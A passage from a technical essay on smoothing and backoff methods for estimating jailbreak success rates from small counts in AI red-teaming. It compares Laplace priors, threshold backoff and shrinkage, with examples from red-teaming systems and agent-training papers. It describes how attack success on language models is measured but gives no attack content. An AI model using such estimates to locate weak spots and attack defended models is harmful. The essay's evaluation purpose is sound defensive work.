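| Estimate | Imaginary successes and failures | Result for 0 in 5 | Typical error at 2% | Typical error at 30% |
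|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw rate | none | 0% | 6.3 points | 20.5 points |
| Laplace | 1 and 1 | 14.3% | 14.4 points | 15.7 points |
| Jeffreys | 0.5 and 0.5 | 8.3% | 9.6 points | 17.4 points |
| Centred on 2%, strength 2 | 0.04 and 1.96 | 0.6% | 4.5 points | 16.7 points |
| Centred on 2%, strength 50 | 1 and 49 | 1.8% | 0.6 points | 25.5 points |

The Jeffreys prior is a common alternative to the uniform prior. *Mean likelihood estimators* (2016) finds that it beats the raw rate over a slightly wider range of true rates than add-one smoothing does, although add-one smoothing can improve on the raw rate by more within its own range. For five attempts, the range starts at about 8.5% with the Jeffreys prior and 13% with add-one smoothing, so a model with a 2% rate falls below both.

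Two pseudo-counts centred on 2% give a more accurate estimate than the raw rate whenever the true rate is between about 0.03% and 56%, so a team loses little by using them even if its guess of 2% is far too low. Fifty pseudo-counts are much better if the guess is right but much worse if the true rate is 30%.

The weaker of these two priors gives the lower estimate because failures reduce it more. After n failures and no successes, the estimate is the prior mean multiplied by k/(n + k), where k is the prior's strength. With k = 2, five failures cut the estimate from 2% to 0.6%, even though an attack with a true success rate of 2% would fail five times in a row 90% of the time. Such a large drop makes sense only if most cells are almost invulnerable and a few are quite weak. This prior assumes so, with 79% of its weight on rates below 0.1%. That may describe attacks on a well-defended model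 fairly well, but a team that chooses this prior should know what it assumes.

### Twenty cells without a success

The Laplace estimates for twenty such cells, each with no successes in five attempts, average 14.3%. A single Laplace estimate on all 100 attempts gives 1/102, or about 1%. The earlier grid of 126 cells shows the same gap.

Smoothing the cells separately adds 20 imaginary successes and 20 imaginary failures to 100 real failures, so the estimated success rate is 20 out of 140, or 14.3%. If every cell really had that rate, the chance of 100 failures in a row would be about one in five million.

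A uniform prior assumes fairly little about one cell's success rate, but twenty independent uniform priors amount to a strong assumption about the average rate. Before any attempts, they put that average at 50%, with a standard deviation of only 6.5 points. They also give each cell a one in six chance of no successes in five attempts, so the chance of this happening in all twenty cells is less than one in a quadrillion. Seeing it in all twenty can therefore discredit the priors, even though seeing it in a single cell can't.

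A better prior can be estimated from many cells together but not from a single count. Nguyen and colleagues prove that choosing the Beta prior that best fits one count leads back to the raw rate.

The pooled rate of 1% is the better summary of the whole grid, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular cell has a rate that low. An attack that works 10% of the time will fail five times in a row 59% of the time. A table of cells should therefore show counts and intervals, and it needs a prior centred on a rate the team can justify.

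### Choosing the mean and the strength

The mean and the strength are separate choices. *Bayesian Statistics* (2024), a review for reliability engineers, gives the example of Beta(2, 3) and Beta(20, 30). Both have a mean of 0.4, but the second has only about an eighth of the variance. For a prior with mean μ, the strength follows from the spread:

a + b = μ(1 − μ)/variance − 1.

A red team could take the prior's mean from tests of an earlier version of the model, or from similar attacks on the same model, and its variance from how widely success rates differed between cells in those tests. With a mean of 2%, a standard deviation of 2 percentage points between cells gives a strength of 48, while a standard deviation of 8 points gives a strength of about 2. Sampling noise makes measured rates vary more than true rates, so the team should subtract the sampling variance first, or the prior will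 be too weak.

Where there are no earlier tests, experts can set a prior by stating a mean rate and a limit that they are 95% sure the true rate is below. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) estimate the risk of a new medical contrast agent that had caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. They set the prior mean at 0.15%, the rate of serious reactions to the old agent, and assume a 95% chance that the new agent's risk is below 0.75%. They fit a Beta(0.042, 27.96) prior to these figures, and the posterior mean after the 167 patients is 0.022%. Laplace's rule would give 1/169, or 0.6%, about four times the old agent's risk.

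The experts' two judgments are consistent with more than one prior, however. Beta(0.22, 149) fits the same mean and 95% point almost exactly, but it gives an estimate of about 0.07%, three times as high. Its median is about one in 5,000, while the median of Beta(0.042, 27.96) is below one in 100 million. Asking the experts for a median as well would show which prior is closer to what they believe.

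Some engineers want the prior to raise low estimates. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) uses the uniform prior for failure probabilities and calls its mean of 1/2 "generally conservative". For a component that must not fail, a high estimate leads engineers to test more. Others find the increase excessive, even in reliability work. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) warns that default priors, such as the uniform prior, can influence the result too strongly when some counts are zero.

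A high estimate isn't always the cautious one, though, because overstating one risk can understate another. Winkler and colleagues became interested in the problem when Smith's newborn daughter tested positive for a rare disorder, after about 13,000 correct negative results from the same experimental test. Using a conservative upper limit of 3 in 13,000 for the false-positive rate, her chance of having the disorder was 1.8%. Using their own estimate of 1 in 14,000, it was 5.3%.

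The same thing can happen when a red team evaluates a defence. Suppose all five attack attempts fail before the defence is added, and all 50 fail afterwards. Laplace smoothing estimates the success rate at 14.3% before and 1.9% after. The defence seems to have cut the rate by a factor of about seven, although the observed rate was zero both times.

### Does an informed prior build in the answer?

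A sceptic could object, with some justification, that a developer who starts from 2% has already decided that the model is safe. With a prior mean of 2%, five successes in five attempts would give an estimate of only 11% if the prior had a strength of 50, but 72% if it had a strength of two.

Gelman (2017), in *worry rigged priors*, answers a similar worry about researchers who bias an analysis in favour of a treatment. He wants a "paper trail" for every modelling decision, including priors, so that readers can see and dispute the assumptions. Leaving out prior knowledge is also an assumption. He traces some exciting but false claims about beauty and the sex ratio of children to a flat prior, which ignored a large literature showing that sex ratios vary very little. Similarly, a red team that uses add-one smoothing, even without stating a prior, starts by assuming that its attacks work half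 the time.

A prior can be stated openly and still be a poor one. Gelman points out that published estimates are often inflated, so copying them doesn't justify a prior. Papers that introduce new attacks may well overstate the usual success rate, since an attack that fails makes a weaker paper. A developer's own tests could understate it if they used attacks that were easy to resist.

So the reply works only if the team fixes the prior before the attempts, says where the mean and strength came from, and publishes the counts so that others can substitute their own prior. The team should also calculate the estimate it would get if every attempt succeeded. If five successes out of five produced an estimate of 11%, a developer would have a good reason to reconsider a strength of 50. If two reasonable priors lead to different decisions, the team needs more attempts.

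### Forty financial tasks

Wu and colleagues tested smoothing on RealFin-Bench, a benchmark of financial reasoning. They ran one agent whose skills changed in response to smoothed success rates and one whose skills changed in response to raw rates, each on 40 tasks. They used two DeepSeek models, Flash and Pro, in two settings. One was the group's own "native" software for running an agent, and the other was an existing system called GenericAgent. These are the numbers of tasks solved, with runs that made no skill changes for comparison:

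| Setting | Model | No skill changes | Raw rates | Smoothed rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native | Flash | 25 | 15 | 28 |
| Native | Pro | 26 | 18 | 28 |
| GenericAgent | Flash | 18 | 21 | 21 |
| GenericAgent | Pro | 24 | 23 | 26 |

If the tasks were independent, the 13-task gap for Flash in the native setting would be about three standard deviations, and the 10-task gap for Pro about 2.3. The three-task lead with GenericAgent could easily be chance. But tasks in a run aren't independent, because an early failure can change the instructions for every later task, so single runs may vary more than this calculation assumes. The group repeated the native Flash comparison with the tasks in another order and got 27 against 15, so a lucky run is unlikely to explain the Flash gap.

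It's much less clear that smoothing caused the gap. Most of it comes from the raw-rate runs, which did ten and eight tasks worse than an agent whose skills never changed. The smoothed runs gained only three and two tasks over the same baseline, which could easily be chance. Many raw-rate runs ended without a valid output because the agent never wrote the requested file or crashed on blank rows in the price data. The native raw-rate runs used about four million tokens, compared with ten or eleven million for the smoothed ones. Wu and colleagues explain that the Bayesian version kept reminders about output files and blank rows in the agent's instructions. A reminder to save the file can help a lot even if the success rate behind it is inaccurate.

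The rules for changing skills also limit how much two pseudo-counts can matter. The system retires a skill after at least three failures if its smoothed success rate is below 45%. It shortens the instructions of a skill with at least three observations and a rate of 72% or more. It repairs a skill when the same kind of failure occurs twice, whatever the rate. If the raw-rate version used the same cutoffs, the two versions would make identical retirement decisions until a skill had nine observations. With four successes and five failures, the raw rate is 44.4% and the smoothed rate is 45.5%, so only the raw-rate version would retire the skill. The versions could differ sooner on shortening, since three successes in four attempts is 75% raw and 67% smoothed. But in one published example, the system decided to retire a RealFin skill after 56 observations, when the two rates can differ by at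 most 1.7 percentage points.

Smoothing may matter more in the part of the system that predicts success in a given situation. That part multiplies the overall success rate by the probabilities of features such as the type of failure or the running time. Without smoothing, one feature value that had never occurred alongside a success would make the product zero. The experiment doesn't separate this effect from the others or measure how accurate any estimate was.

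A cleaner test would give both versions the same reminders, repeat each run many times, and include a third version with a different prior. Even a clear win for add-one smoothing would be weak evidence about well-defended models, because the agents here solved between 37.5% and 70% of their tasks, well inside the range where the formula favours add-one smoothing.

### CART: untested categories that score zero

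Some red-teaming systems don't smooth the rates they record. *CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which one model writes tests, a target model responds, and a judge scores the result. For each category of risk, the system keeps a "weakness profile", the plain average of the scores so far. A test without a failure scores zero, and a failure can score up to five depending on its severity and other factors. A category with no tests also gets zero, so it looks the same as one that has passed a hundred tests.

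The system does smooth when it decides what to test next. Like RedTWIZ, it uses Thompson sampling with a uniform prior, so the zero doesn't stop it from choosing an untested category.

In a 99-round run, the first 12 rounds tested each of 12 categories once and found no failures, so every category scored zero. Laplace smoothing would have given each one a failure rate of 33%. The first failure came in round 13. The search put 58 of the 87 tests after round 12 into two categories. The other ten got about four tests each over the whole run, so few that finding no failures in a category would mean little.

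Zhang and colleagues say that a reported zero doesn't prove safety, and one of their tables supports this. It breaks risk down by the ability tested. Four of the seven target models score 0.000 under CART for keeping tool use within its proper limits, but all four score above zero when the researchers replay the original benchmark prompts. The two sets of tests differ, so the replay scores can't be used to correct the CART scores, but they do show that such failures exist. The table marks combinations without observations with a dash, which is clearer than the profile's zero. It doesn't give the number of tests behind each score, and the researchers say that readers would need those counts and uncertainty intervals before relying on small differences.

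Pseudo-counts would work for these averages too, even though the scores aren't simple successes and failures. Add k imaginary tests, each with a typical score m:

(sum of scores + km)/(n + k).

With m = 0.5 and k = 4, an untested category scores 0.5, one with a single clean test scores 0.4, and one with a hundred clean tests scores 0.02. The typical score could come from related categories. Zhang and colleagues suggest grouping categories into branches to choose tests, because with a fixed number of tests, a long list leaves too few per category for reliable estimates. A branch's average could also be used for a category that has too few tests of its own.

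## A model of cyberattack sequences: backing off below a minimum count

Giving a category its branch's average when it has too few tests of its own is a form of backoff, and it needs a rule for what counts as too few. *Operationalizing Cybersecurity Governance for Mitigation Planning with Attack-Path Modeling and Reinforcement Learning* (Huff, Dale and colleagues, 2026) uses a fixed minimum count. The paper covers intrusions into computer networks, not attacks on AI models. Its model predicts an intruder's next technique from the preceding ones, as part of a system that helps organisations choose defences on a limited budget. The techniques come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue with about 900 entries, and the sequences come from structured records of documented intrusions.

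### The rule

The context is the list of techniques that the intruder used most recently. A longer list says more about what comes next, but the records contain fewer examples of it. Write C(c) for the number of times context c occurs, C(c, a) for the number of times technique a comes next, and |V| for the number of possible techniques. The estimated probability of a is

- [C(c, a) + α]/[C(c) + α|V|] if C(c) ≥ m,
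- the estimate for a shorter context if C(c) < m,
- 1/|V| if no context is left.

The first line is Laplace smoothing for many outcomes, with α imaginary observations of each technique instead of one. If m is 5 and the last three techniques have occurred together only twice, the model uses the last two instead, or just the last one if those two have also occurred together fewer than five times.

A documented intrusion can branch into several sequences, so the researchers weight the counts so that the weights of each intrusion's sequences add up to one. A context that appears once in each of an intrusion's four branches therefore counts as one observation, not four. Red teams have a similar problem with near-copies of one prompt, because five near-copies can meet a minimum count of five without supplying five independent results.

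The last line of the rule is weaker than it needs to be because, when no context is left, it treats all techniques as equally likely instead of using each technique's overall frequency. The equivalent for attack success would be to fall back to 50% instead of the pooled rate.

Huff and colleagues caution that their model captures what attackers typically do next, not what succeeds. The ratio can't be a success rate because C(c) is the number of times the context occurred, not the number of times anyone tried technique a. A technique may appear often in the data because it takes little effort or because analysts are good at spotting it. The simulation calculates the chance of success separately, from the defences the organisation has chosen.

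### Four times in five becomes 2.4%

In the paper's worked example, a context has occurred five times. One technique came next four times and another came next once. With α = 1 and 200 possible techniques, the estimate for the first is

(4 + 1)/(5 + 200) = 5/205, or 2.4%.

The raw rate is 4/5, or 80%. Each technique that never came next gets 1/205, or 0.5%, and all 198 of them together get 96.6%. With only two outcomes, success and failure, the same counts would give a smoothed rate of (4 + 1)/(5 + 2), or 71%.

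The difference comes entirely from the number of pseudo-counts, which is 200 in one case and two in the other. If the technique still came next 80% of the time, the 200-outcome estimate would need about 1,650 observations to reach 71%. With α = 0.01, the pseudo-counts again total two, and the estimate is 57% without more observations.

A probability of 2.4% is high enough for a search that ranks techniques, which will put this one first because it is still five times as likely as any that never came next. But a simulation that drew its next step from this distribution would pick a technique never recorded in that context 97% of the time. The researchers want some exploration beyond the records, although this seems like a lot. Their appendix doesn't give a value for m, and none of their published ablations changes m or α, so the experiments don't show how much the rule contributes.

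Smoothing this heavy also undermines the backoff. Suppose the one-technique version of the two-technique context above has 300 observations, and the same technique came next in 150 of them. The shorter context gives 151/500, or 30%. The longer one gives only 2.4%, even though its evidence for the technique is stronger. If m is 5, the model uses the longer context and gets the worse estimate.

### Why language modelling gave up adding one

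Researchers in speech recognition met this problem decades earlier when predicting the next word from the preceding one or two. Manning and Schütze (1999), in *Foundations of Statistical Natural Language Processing*, calculate that a vocabulary of 20,000 words requires 400 million probabilities if the context is one word and 8 trillion if it is two. Most of these word sequences never appear even in a large collection of text. In one experiment with 1.5 million words of patent text, 23% of the three-word sequences in further text from the same source were new. Raw rates give such sequences a probability of zero, and because a sentence's probability is the product of the probabilities of its words in context, a single zero makes the probability of the whole sentence zero.

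Adding one to every count removes the zeros but moves far too much probability to word pairs that have never occurred. The standard demonstration comes from Church and Gale (1989), *Enhanced Good-Turing and Cat.Cal*. They split 44 million words of news text into two similar halves, counted the word pairs in one half, and checked how often the same pairs occurred in the other. The vocabulary of 400,653 words allows about 160 billion pairs, so adding one to each count adds 160 billion imaginary observations to 22 million real ones.

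Manning and Schütze calculate that this gives 46.5% of the probability to unseen pairs, but they use 75 billion unseen pairs, and Church and Gale counted about 160 billion. With Church and Gale's count, the share is 99.98%. Only about 9% of the pairs in the second half of the text were new.

This table shows how often a pair should turn up in the second half under each method, given its count in the first:

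| Count in first half | Adding one | Good-Turing | Actual average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000137 | 0.0000128 | 0.0000127 |
| 1 | 0.000274 | 0.446 | 0.448 |
| 2 | 0.000411 | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| 5 | 0.000822 | 4.19 | 4.22 |

For a pair seen once, adding one to every count predicts about a 1,600th of the true frequency. William Gale and Kenneth Church made this criticism in several papers, including "Poor Estimates of Context are Worse than None". *A Comparison of Two Smoothing Methods for Word Bigram Models* cites their finding that imaginary initial counts give very poor estimates for pairs that occur in the training data. Manning and Schütze give an example from Jane Austen's novels, in which they add half an observation per word instead of one. Their smoothed model, which uses the preceding word, makes the clause "she was inferior to both sisters" more than 500 times less likely than a model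 that ignores context.

### What replaced it

The Good-Turing estimate in the table adjusts each count by using the number of pairs that share it. If N_r pairs occurred r times, each of them gets the adjusted count

r* = (r + 1) × N_(r+1)/N_r.

In the news text, 2,053,146 pairs occurred once and 458,136 occurred twice, so a pair seen once counts as 2 × 458,136/2,053,146, or 0.446. The total probability of unseen pairs is the number of pairs seen once divided by the number of observations, which here is 9.3%, very close to the observed rate.

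Good-Turing alone doesn't determine how to divide that 9.3% among the unseen pairs, but the method in *Estimation of Probabilities from Sparse Data for the Language Model Component* (Katz, 1987) does. It discounts the words that have followed a context and divides the freed probability among the words that haven't, in proportion to their estimates from a shorter context. If the longer context has never occurred, the method uses only the estimates from the shorter one.

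Katz's backoff method made the term common, but it differs from the threshold rule. It uses a context that has occurred even once, and backs off only for words that never followed that context. Katz also recommends leaving counts above about 5 undiscounted because they are reliable enough. That 5 isn't a minimum number of observations for a context, so it doesn't support choosing m = 5.

Frederick Jelinek and Robert Mercer had proposed another solution in 1980, which mixes the two estimates every time:

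λ × (raw rate in this context) + (1 − λ) × (estimate from a shorter context).

The weight λ is usually larger for contexts with more observations. It has to be estimated on text that wasn't used to calculate the raw rates, because on the same text the best-fitting λ is always 1. In Katz's own test, on 100 sentences, the two methods performed almost equally. With two words of context, backoff had a perplexity of 88, compared with 89 for Jelinek and Mercer's method. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options for the next word under the model, so lower is better.

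Chen and Goodman (1996), in *An Empirical Study of Smoothing Techniques for Language Modeling*, ran a much larger comparison, with up to ten million sentences of training text. Additive smoothing performed poorly. Katz's method did well throughout, as did Jelinek and Mercer's with weights fitted on separate text. One of the best methods with two words of context kept the pseudo-counts but gave each word a share in proportion to its probability in the shorter context, as MacKay and Peto (1995) had argued for. With two outcomes, this is the shrinkage formula given earlier.

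### Which lessons apply to success and failure

The main objection to adding one to each count largely disappears with two outcomes, because this adds only two pseudo-counts, which twenty real attempts easily outweigh. Good-Turing has no direct use within a cell, since it needs many possible outcomes to count how many occurred once, twice and so on. There is also no need to redistribute probability, because the probability of failure is one minus the probability of success.

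A second objection does apply. Chen and Goodman point out that adding one gives "burnish the" and "burnish thou" the same probability if neither has occurred, although "the" is much more common. In the same way, Laplace smoothing estimates a 50% success rate for every untested cell, whether it combines a strong attack with a weakly defended category or a weak attack with a well-defended one. Church and Gale grouped unseen pairs by how common their two words were, which let them distinguish about 1,200 probabilities among pairs with a count of zero. A red team has far less data, but it can at least use what it knows about the attack and the category separately.

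A team needs separate data to choose m, just as it does to fit λ. If it chooses m by checking how well the estimates match the attempts that produced them, the cells' own raw rates will always fit best.

### Three successes in four, reported as 10%

Now apply the threshold rule to attack success, with m = 5, Laplace smoothing for cells that reach the minimum, and a pooled rate of 10% for those that don't:

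| Successes/attempts | Raw rate | Laplace | Backoff with m = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0/4 | 0% | 17% | 10% |
| 0/5 | 0% | 14% | 14% |
| 3/4 | 75% | 67% | 10% |
| 3/5 | 60% | 57% | 57% |
| 4/5 | 80% | 71% | 71% |

A cell with three successes in four attempts has a reported rate of 10%. A fifth attempt raises the estimate to 71% if it succeeds, and to 57% even if it fails, although it adds little evidence to the first four.

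Even for a cell with no successes, the estimate rises from 10% after four failures to 14% after five, because Laplace smoothing pulls it towards 50%. This happens whenever the pooled rate is below 1/(m + 2). To avoid it, m must be at least 8 if the pooled rate is 10%, and at least 48 if it is 2%. Using two pseudo-counts centred on the pooled rate also avoids it, giving 0.2/7, or 3%, after five failures. The larger jump would remain, since the estimate for a cell with four successes in five attempts would still rise to 60%.

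The jump can mislead both planners and readers. A planner that picks the cell with the highest estimate would choose one with five failures in five attempts (14%) over one with three successes in four (10%), and might never make the fifth attempt on the second cell that would reveal the weak spot. A reader comparing two versions of a model might see 10% for one and 71% for the other, even though the records are 3/4 and 4/5.

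The rule discards the results of small cells, even when they are surprising. If a cell's true rate were 10%, four attempts would produce three or more successes only 0.4% of the time. A team with hundreds of cells should expect this occasionally by chance, but it should still retest such a cell before reporting 10%.

Threshold backoff is easy to check because every reported figure is either the cell's own estimate or a pooled rate, and anyone with the counts can reproduce it. Smooth weighting avoids the jump at the minimum count, but the team must choose how strongly to pull each estimate toward the pooled rate. A team that prefers the threshold should mark which figures are pooled.

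### Choosing the minimum

A larger m protects against flukes but hides real weaknesses for longer. In a grid of 126 cells that all have a true rate of 10%, five attempts per cell will produce about one cell with three or more successes, which the rule will report at 57% or higher. With m = 10 and ten attempts per cell, a reported rate that high will appear in only about one grid in fifty. But the team needs 1,260 attempts instead of 630 to get every cell to the minimum, and a cell with nine successes in nine attempts is still reported at 10%.

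One way to set m is to decide how much noise in the raw rate is acceptable. At a true rate of 10%, nine attempts give the raw rate a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and 36 attempts reduce it to 5 points. This method ignores how far the cell's true rate is from the pooled one, which also affects the break-even number of attempts.

A study of English grammar shows how low the best minimum count can be. In *Prepositional Phrase Attachment through a Backed-Off Model*, Collins and Brooks (1995) predict whether a phrase belongs with the verb or the noun before it. In "joined the board as a nonexecutive director", for example, the last four words belong with "joined". The problem has two outcomes, like attack success. The context is four words (the verb, the noun, the preposition and the noun after it), and about 95% of the combinations in the test data never occurred in the 20,801 training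 examples.

Collins and Brooks back off from four words to three, then two, then the preposition alone. They got the best results by using any context that had occurred even once, and were right in 84.1% of 3,097 test cases. When they ignored counts below five, accuracy fell to 81.6%. The number of cases decided by the preposition alone rose from 216 to 936, and those decisions were right only about 71% of the time.

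This is good evidence against throwing away small counts when making a decision. It's weaker evidence about reported rates, because the test only checked whether each estimate was on the correct side of 50%. One success in one attempt gives a raw rate of 100%. If the true rate is 60%, that is on the correct side but 40 percentage points too high. Collins and Brooks didn't smooth their counts, and they suggest smoothing might improve the results further.

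A red team could choose its own minimum, m, by holding out some attempts, estimating every cell from the rest with several values of m, and checking which value best predicts the held-out results. Squared error is a better measure than the share of correct guesses because it penalises a reported 71% when the true rate is 60%. Since the team is choosing only one number, it can combine the errors from all the cells, and a fairly small held-out set may be enough.

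### Which context to drop first

Backoff for word sequences has an obvious order, since it drops the most distant word first. The intrusion model likewise drops the earliest technique first. Harm category, attack type and target have no such order. Dropping the target from a cell pools the same attack type and harm category over all targets. Dropping the attack type instead pools all attacks in that category on the same target, which can give a very different rate.

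Collins and Brooks had the same choice, so they tested each possible set of words on separate data. They found that the preposition mattered most. On its own it gave 72.1% accuracy, compared with 55.7% for the best of the other three words. Each of the seven sets with the preposition did better than any of the seven without it, so they never dropped it. *Attaching Multiple Prepositional Phrases*, which extends the method to sentences with several such phrases, keeps the preposition for the same reason.

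For a red team, this means dropping the context that makes the least difference to the success rate. We can run a small test of this with the RedTWIZ tournament counts. The attack type Red-DAT succeeded in one of 12 attempts (8%) against Defender 5. Horal and colleagues also used it against two other defenders, where it succeeded in 28.5% of 49 attempts and 66.7% of 48.

Without the 12 attempts, we could estimate Red-DAT's success rate against Defender 5 in two ways. Ignoring the target gives Red-DAT's rate against the other two defenders, which is 46 out of 97, or 47%. Ignoring the attack type gives the rate of all other attacks on Defender 5, which is 30 out of 188, or 16%. The second estimate is much closer to the rate observed in the 12 attempts. Those attempts are consistent with true rates from about 2% to 36%, which makes 16% plausible but hardly 47%.

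The target mattered more than the attack type here, but it won't always. Against Claude in the earlier simulation, RedTreez did far better than the other attack types, so dropping the attack type would have hidden Claude's main weakness. Harm category made little visible difference in the RedTWIZ data, which suggests dropping it first, but those cells had so few attempts that real differences could have gone unnoticed.

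A team can combine several backoff orders instead of choosing one. When Collins and Brooks dropped one word, they added the counts from all three sets of three words that included the preposition, which worked better than averaging the three rates. For Red-DAT and Defender 5, adding the counts gives 76 out of 285, or 27%, compared with 32% for the plain average. Both are worse estimates than the 16% from the target alone, because they still include results from much weaker defenders.

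If the report compares targets, the target should be the last context dropped, even if attack type affects the rates more, because two models with estimates pooled from the same attempts will look equally safe whatever their real difference. Estimates for a new target with no attempts still have to come from other models until testing begins.

### Backoff in published systems

A limited search found no published red-teaming system that combines Laplace smoothing with threshold backoff to estimate attack success rates. Huff and colleagues have a second fallback that is closer to the problem, which estimates how well a defence works against a technique. If there is even one rating for the exact adversary, they use it. Otherwise they use ratings for adversaries of similar type and sophistication, and if there are none, the average over all adversaries. A language model proposes these ratings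 on a five-point scale and analysts check them, so there are no successes and failures to smooth.

In red-teaming, *JailbreakSkill* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2026) first tries attack methods that have no results in a risk category, in a fixed order. It ranks the others by their raw average score in that category plus an exploration bonus. Backoff could improve the fixed order with little extra work, by starting with the methods that had worked best in other categories.

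## EvoSteer: weighted averages of task, category and overall rates

Shrinkage avoids the sudden jump of threshold backoff by blending a cell's own rate with the pooled rate at every count. *EvoSteer* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies shrinkage at several levels in turn and reports the strength chosen for each. It trains teams of AI agents to answer questions, solve mathematics problems and write code rather than testing attacks, so a success is a good outcome. Like a red team, though, it has to estimate success rates from very few runs, for tasks instead of cells.

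### Three rates in a chain

EvoSteer trains an "orchestrator", a language model that assembles a team of agents one step at a time. A run's score means little unless one knows how hard the task was. The system therefore also runs an untrained copy of the orchestrator, called the reference, and estimates how often the reference succeeds at each task. Each training step adds only two ordinary reference runs per task, so the estimate also draws on the task's category and on all tasks together:

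- overall rate = all successes / all runs, or 1/2 if there are no runs
- category rate = (category successes + 2 × overall rate)/(category runs + 2)
- starting rate = (n₀p₀ + 4 × category rate)/(n₀ + 4)
- task rate = (task successes + 0.5 × starting rate)/(task runs + 0.5)

The strengths are 2, 4 and 0.5. The third line is for tasks that have a prior success rate p₀, which counts as n₀ runs, up to 20. If a task has no prior rate, n₀ is zero, the two 4s cancel, and the starting rate is the category rate.

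Suppose there is no such prior, and the reference has succeeded in 30 of 300 runs overall, in 6 of 20 in the category, and in neither of two runs on the task. Then

overall rate = 30/300 = 10%,

category rate = (6 + 2 × 0.10)/(20 + 2) = 6.2/22 = 28.2%,

task rate = (0 + 0.5 × 0.282)/(2 + 0.5) = 0.141/2.5 = 5.6%.

The task's own record has 80% of the weight, the category's raw rate of 30% has 18%, and the overall rate of 10% has the remaining 2%. A task with no runs would get 28.2%, and a task in an untested category would get 10%. The chain therefore backs off gradually from the task rate to the category rate to the overall rate, without a minimum count.

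EvoSteer compares individual runs with these estimates, so it removes a reference run from the task's count before scoring it, to avoid comparing the run partly with itself. The paper gives an example with one success, one failure and a starting rate of 50%. Scoring the success leaves only the failure, and the estimate is 0.25/1.5, or 1/6. Scoring the failure leaves only the success, and the estimate is 1.25/1.5, or 5/6. Two estimates for one task are fine for judging individual runs, but a red team's report needs one figure per cell. That figure should count every attempt, which here gives 1.25/2.5, or 1/2.

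The scored run stays in the category and overall counts, so it still slightly influences its own estimate. By contrast, *Shrinking the Variance* (Zeng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), which uses shrinkage to train reasoning models, leaves the scored response out of its prompt's average and the whole prompt out of the pooled average. The training signal would be biased if the estimate depended on the response being scored.

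Leaving a cell out of its own category rate also prevents its results from being counted twice. If a category has only one tested cell, with three successes in four attempts, and the overall rate is 10%, EvoSteer's formulas give a category rate of 53% and a cell rate of 73%. Without the cell's own attempts, the category rate falls back to the overall 10%, and the cell rate is 68%.

The last strength, half a run, is very weak. Two failures cut the estimate from 28.2% to 5.6%, although a task with a true rate of 28.2% would produce two failures 52% of the time. Zhang and colleagues have some evidence for giving a task's own results this much weight. When they tested whether the estimates could predict which reference runs would succeed, a randomly chosen success had a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure about 81% of the time. Using the average for the task's family instead gave 51%.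 Chance would give 50%, so the family average was almost useless for telling easy tasks from hard ones.

This test only checks the order of the estimates, though, which can be right even when the estimates are far too high or too low. The researchers also replaced the measured rate with a learned number, which lowered the system's average score by 6.59 points on the six benchmarks it had trained for. That shows the measured rate is useful, but none of their ablations varies the strengths.

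### The best strength is also the break-even count

How strong the pull should be depends on how much the true rates differ. Let p be the average true rate over a large group of cells, and suppose the team knows it accurately. Let w be the weight on a cell's raw rate. If the cell's true rate is θ, the error of the weighted average is

w(s/n − θ) + (1 − w)(p − θ).

The first part is sampling noise, which averages zero whatever θ is. Squaring the error and averaging over cells therefore leaves no cross term:

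average squared error = w²σ²/n + (1 − w)²τ².

Here τ² is the variance of the true rates between cells, and σ² = E[θ(1 − θ)] is the variance of a single attempt within a cell, averaged over cells. Raising w increases the first term and reduces the second. Setting the derivative to zero gives wσ²/n = (1 − w)τ², so the best weight is

w = n/(n + σ²/τ²).

This is the shrinkage formula with k = σ²/τ². The earlier derivation assumed normally distributed estimates, but Zeng and colleagues prove the same result, apart from a small correction for estimating the pooled rate, without assuming any particular distribution.

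The best number of pseudo-counts, σ²/τ², is also the number of attempts above which a cell's raw rate is more accurate on average than the pooled rate. Averaged over cells, the squared error is σ²/n for the raw rate and τ² for a known pooled rate. The two errors are equal when n = σ²/τ², and an even mix of the two rates then has half the squared error of either.

With the best weight, the error formula gives σ²/(n + k). A raw rate from n + k attempts would have the same error, so using a well-chosen pooled rate reduces the error as much as k extra attempts in every cell would.

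With a pooled rate of 10%, k is 35 if the true rates have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points between cells, 8 if it is 10 points, and 1.25 if it is 20 points. Since σ² = p(1 − p) − τ², k = p(1 − p)/τ² − 1. This is the formula given earlier for the strength of a Beta prior, so the two approaches agree.

By the same formula, EvoSteer's strength of half a run is best around a category rate of 28.2% if the tasks' success rates have a standard deviation of about 37 points. Most tasks would then have to fail almost always or succeed almost always. That is plausible for a fixed model on mathematics problems, because it can often solve a given problem either consistently or not at all. A red team would need evidence that its attacks behave the same way before using so little shrinkage.

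Threshold backoff does fairly well in this comparison. If a team sets the minimum at k and uses raw rates above it, the average squared error is at most twice that of the best weighted average. The ratio of the two errors is (n + k)/k below the minimum and (n + k)/n above it. If the minimum is far from k, the ratio can be much higher than 2.

Each level of a chain needs its own smoothing strength, because cells may differ more within a category than categories differ from one another. EvoSteer's category formula also ignores how many cells a category's attempts cover. Suppose the true rates in each of two categories average 25%, with a standard deviation of 20 points between cells. If the first category has twenty attempts spread evenly over ten cells, the estimate of its average has a standard deviation of 10.7 points. If the second has twenty attempts spread over only two cells, the standard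 deviation is 16.5 points, because those two cells may happen to be unusual. The second category should be pulled more strongly towards the overall rate, but the formula treats both alike. Zhang and colleagues give a similar warning about another of their estimates, which groups runs by the structure of the team. One run can visit the same structure several times, and those visits aren't independent evidence because they share one outcome.

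### Five attempts, four estimates

A cell with five attempts shows how the choices compare. Suppose the pooled rate is 10% and the strength is 5, so that the shrunken estimate lies halfway between the raw rate and the pooled one. For any such estimate with centre p and strength k, the EvoSteer paper gives

bias = k(p − θ)/(n + k) and variance = nθ(1 − θ)/(n + k)².

The raw rate is the case k = 0, and Laplace smoothing is the case k = 2 with a centre of 50%. As k grows without limit, the estimate becomes the pooled rate. The table gives the bias, standard deviation (SD) and typical error (root mean squared error) in percentage points:

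| Estimate | Bias at 5% | SD at 5% | Typical error at 5% | Bias at 40% | SD at 40% | Typical error at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0 | 9.7 | 9.7 | 0 | 21.9 | 21.9 |
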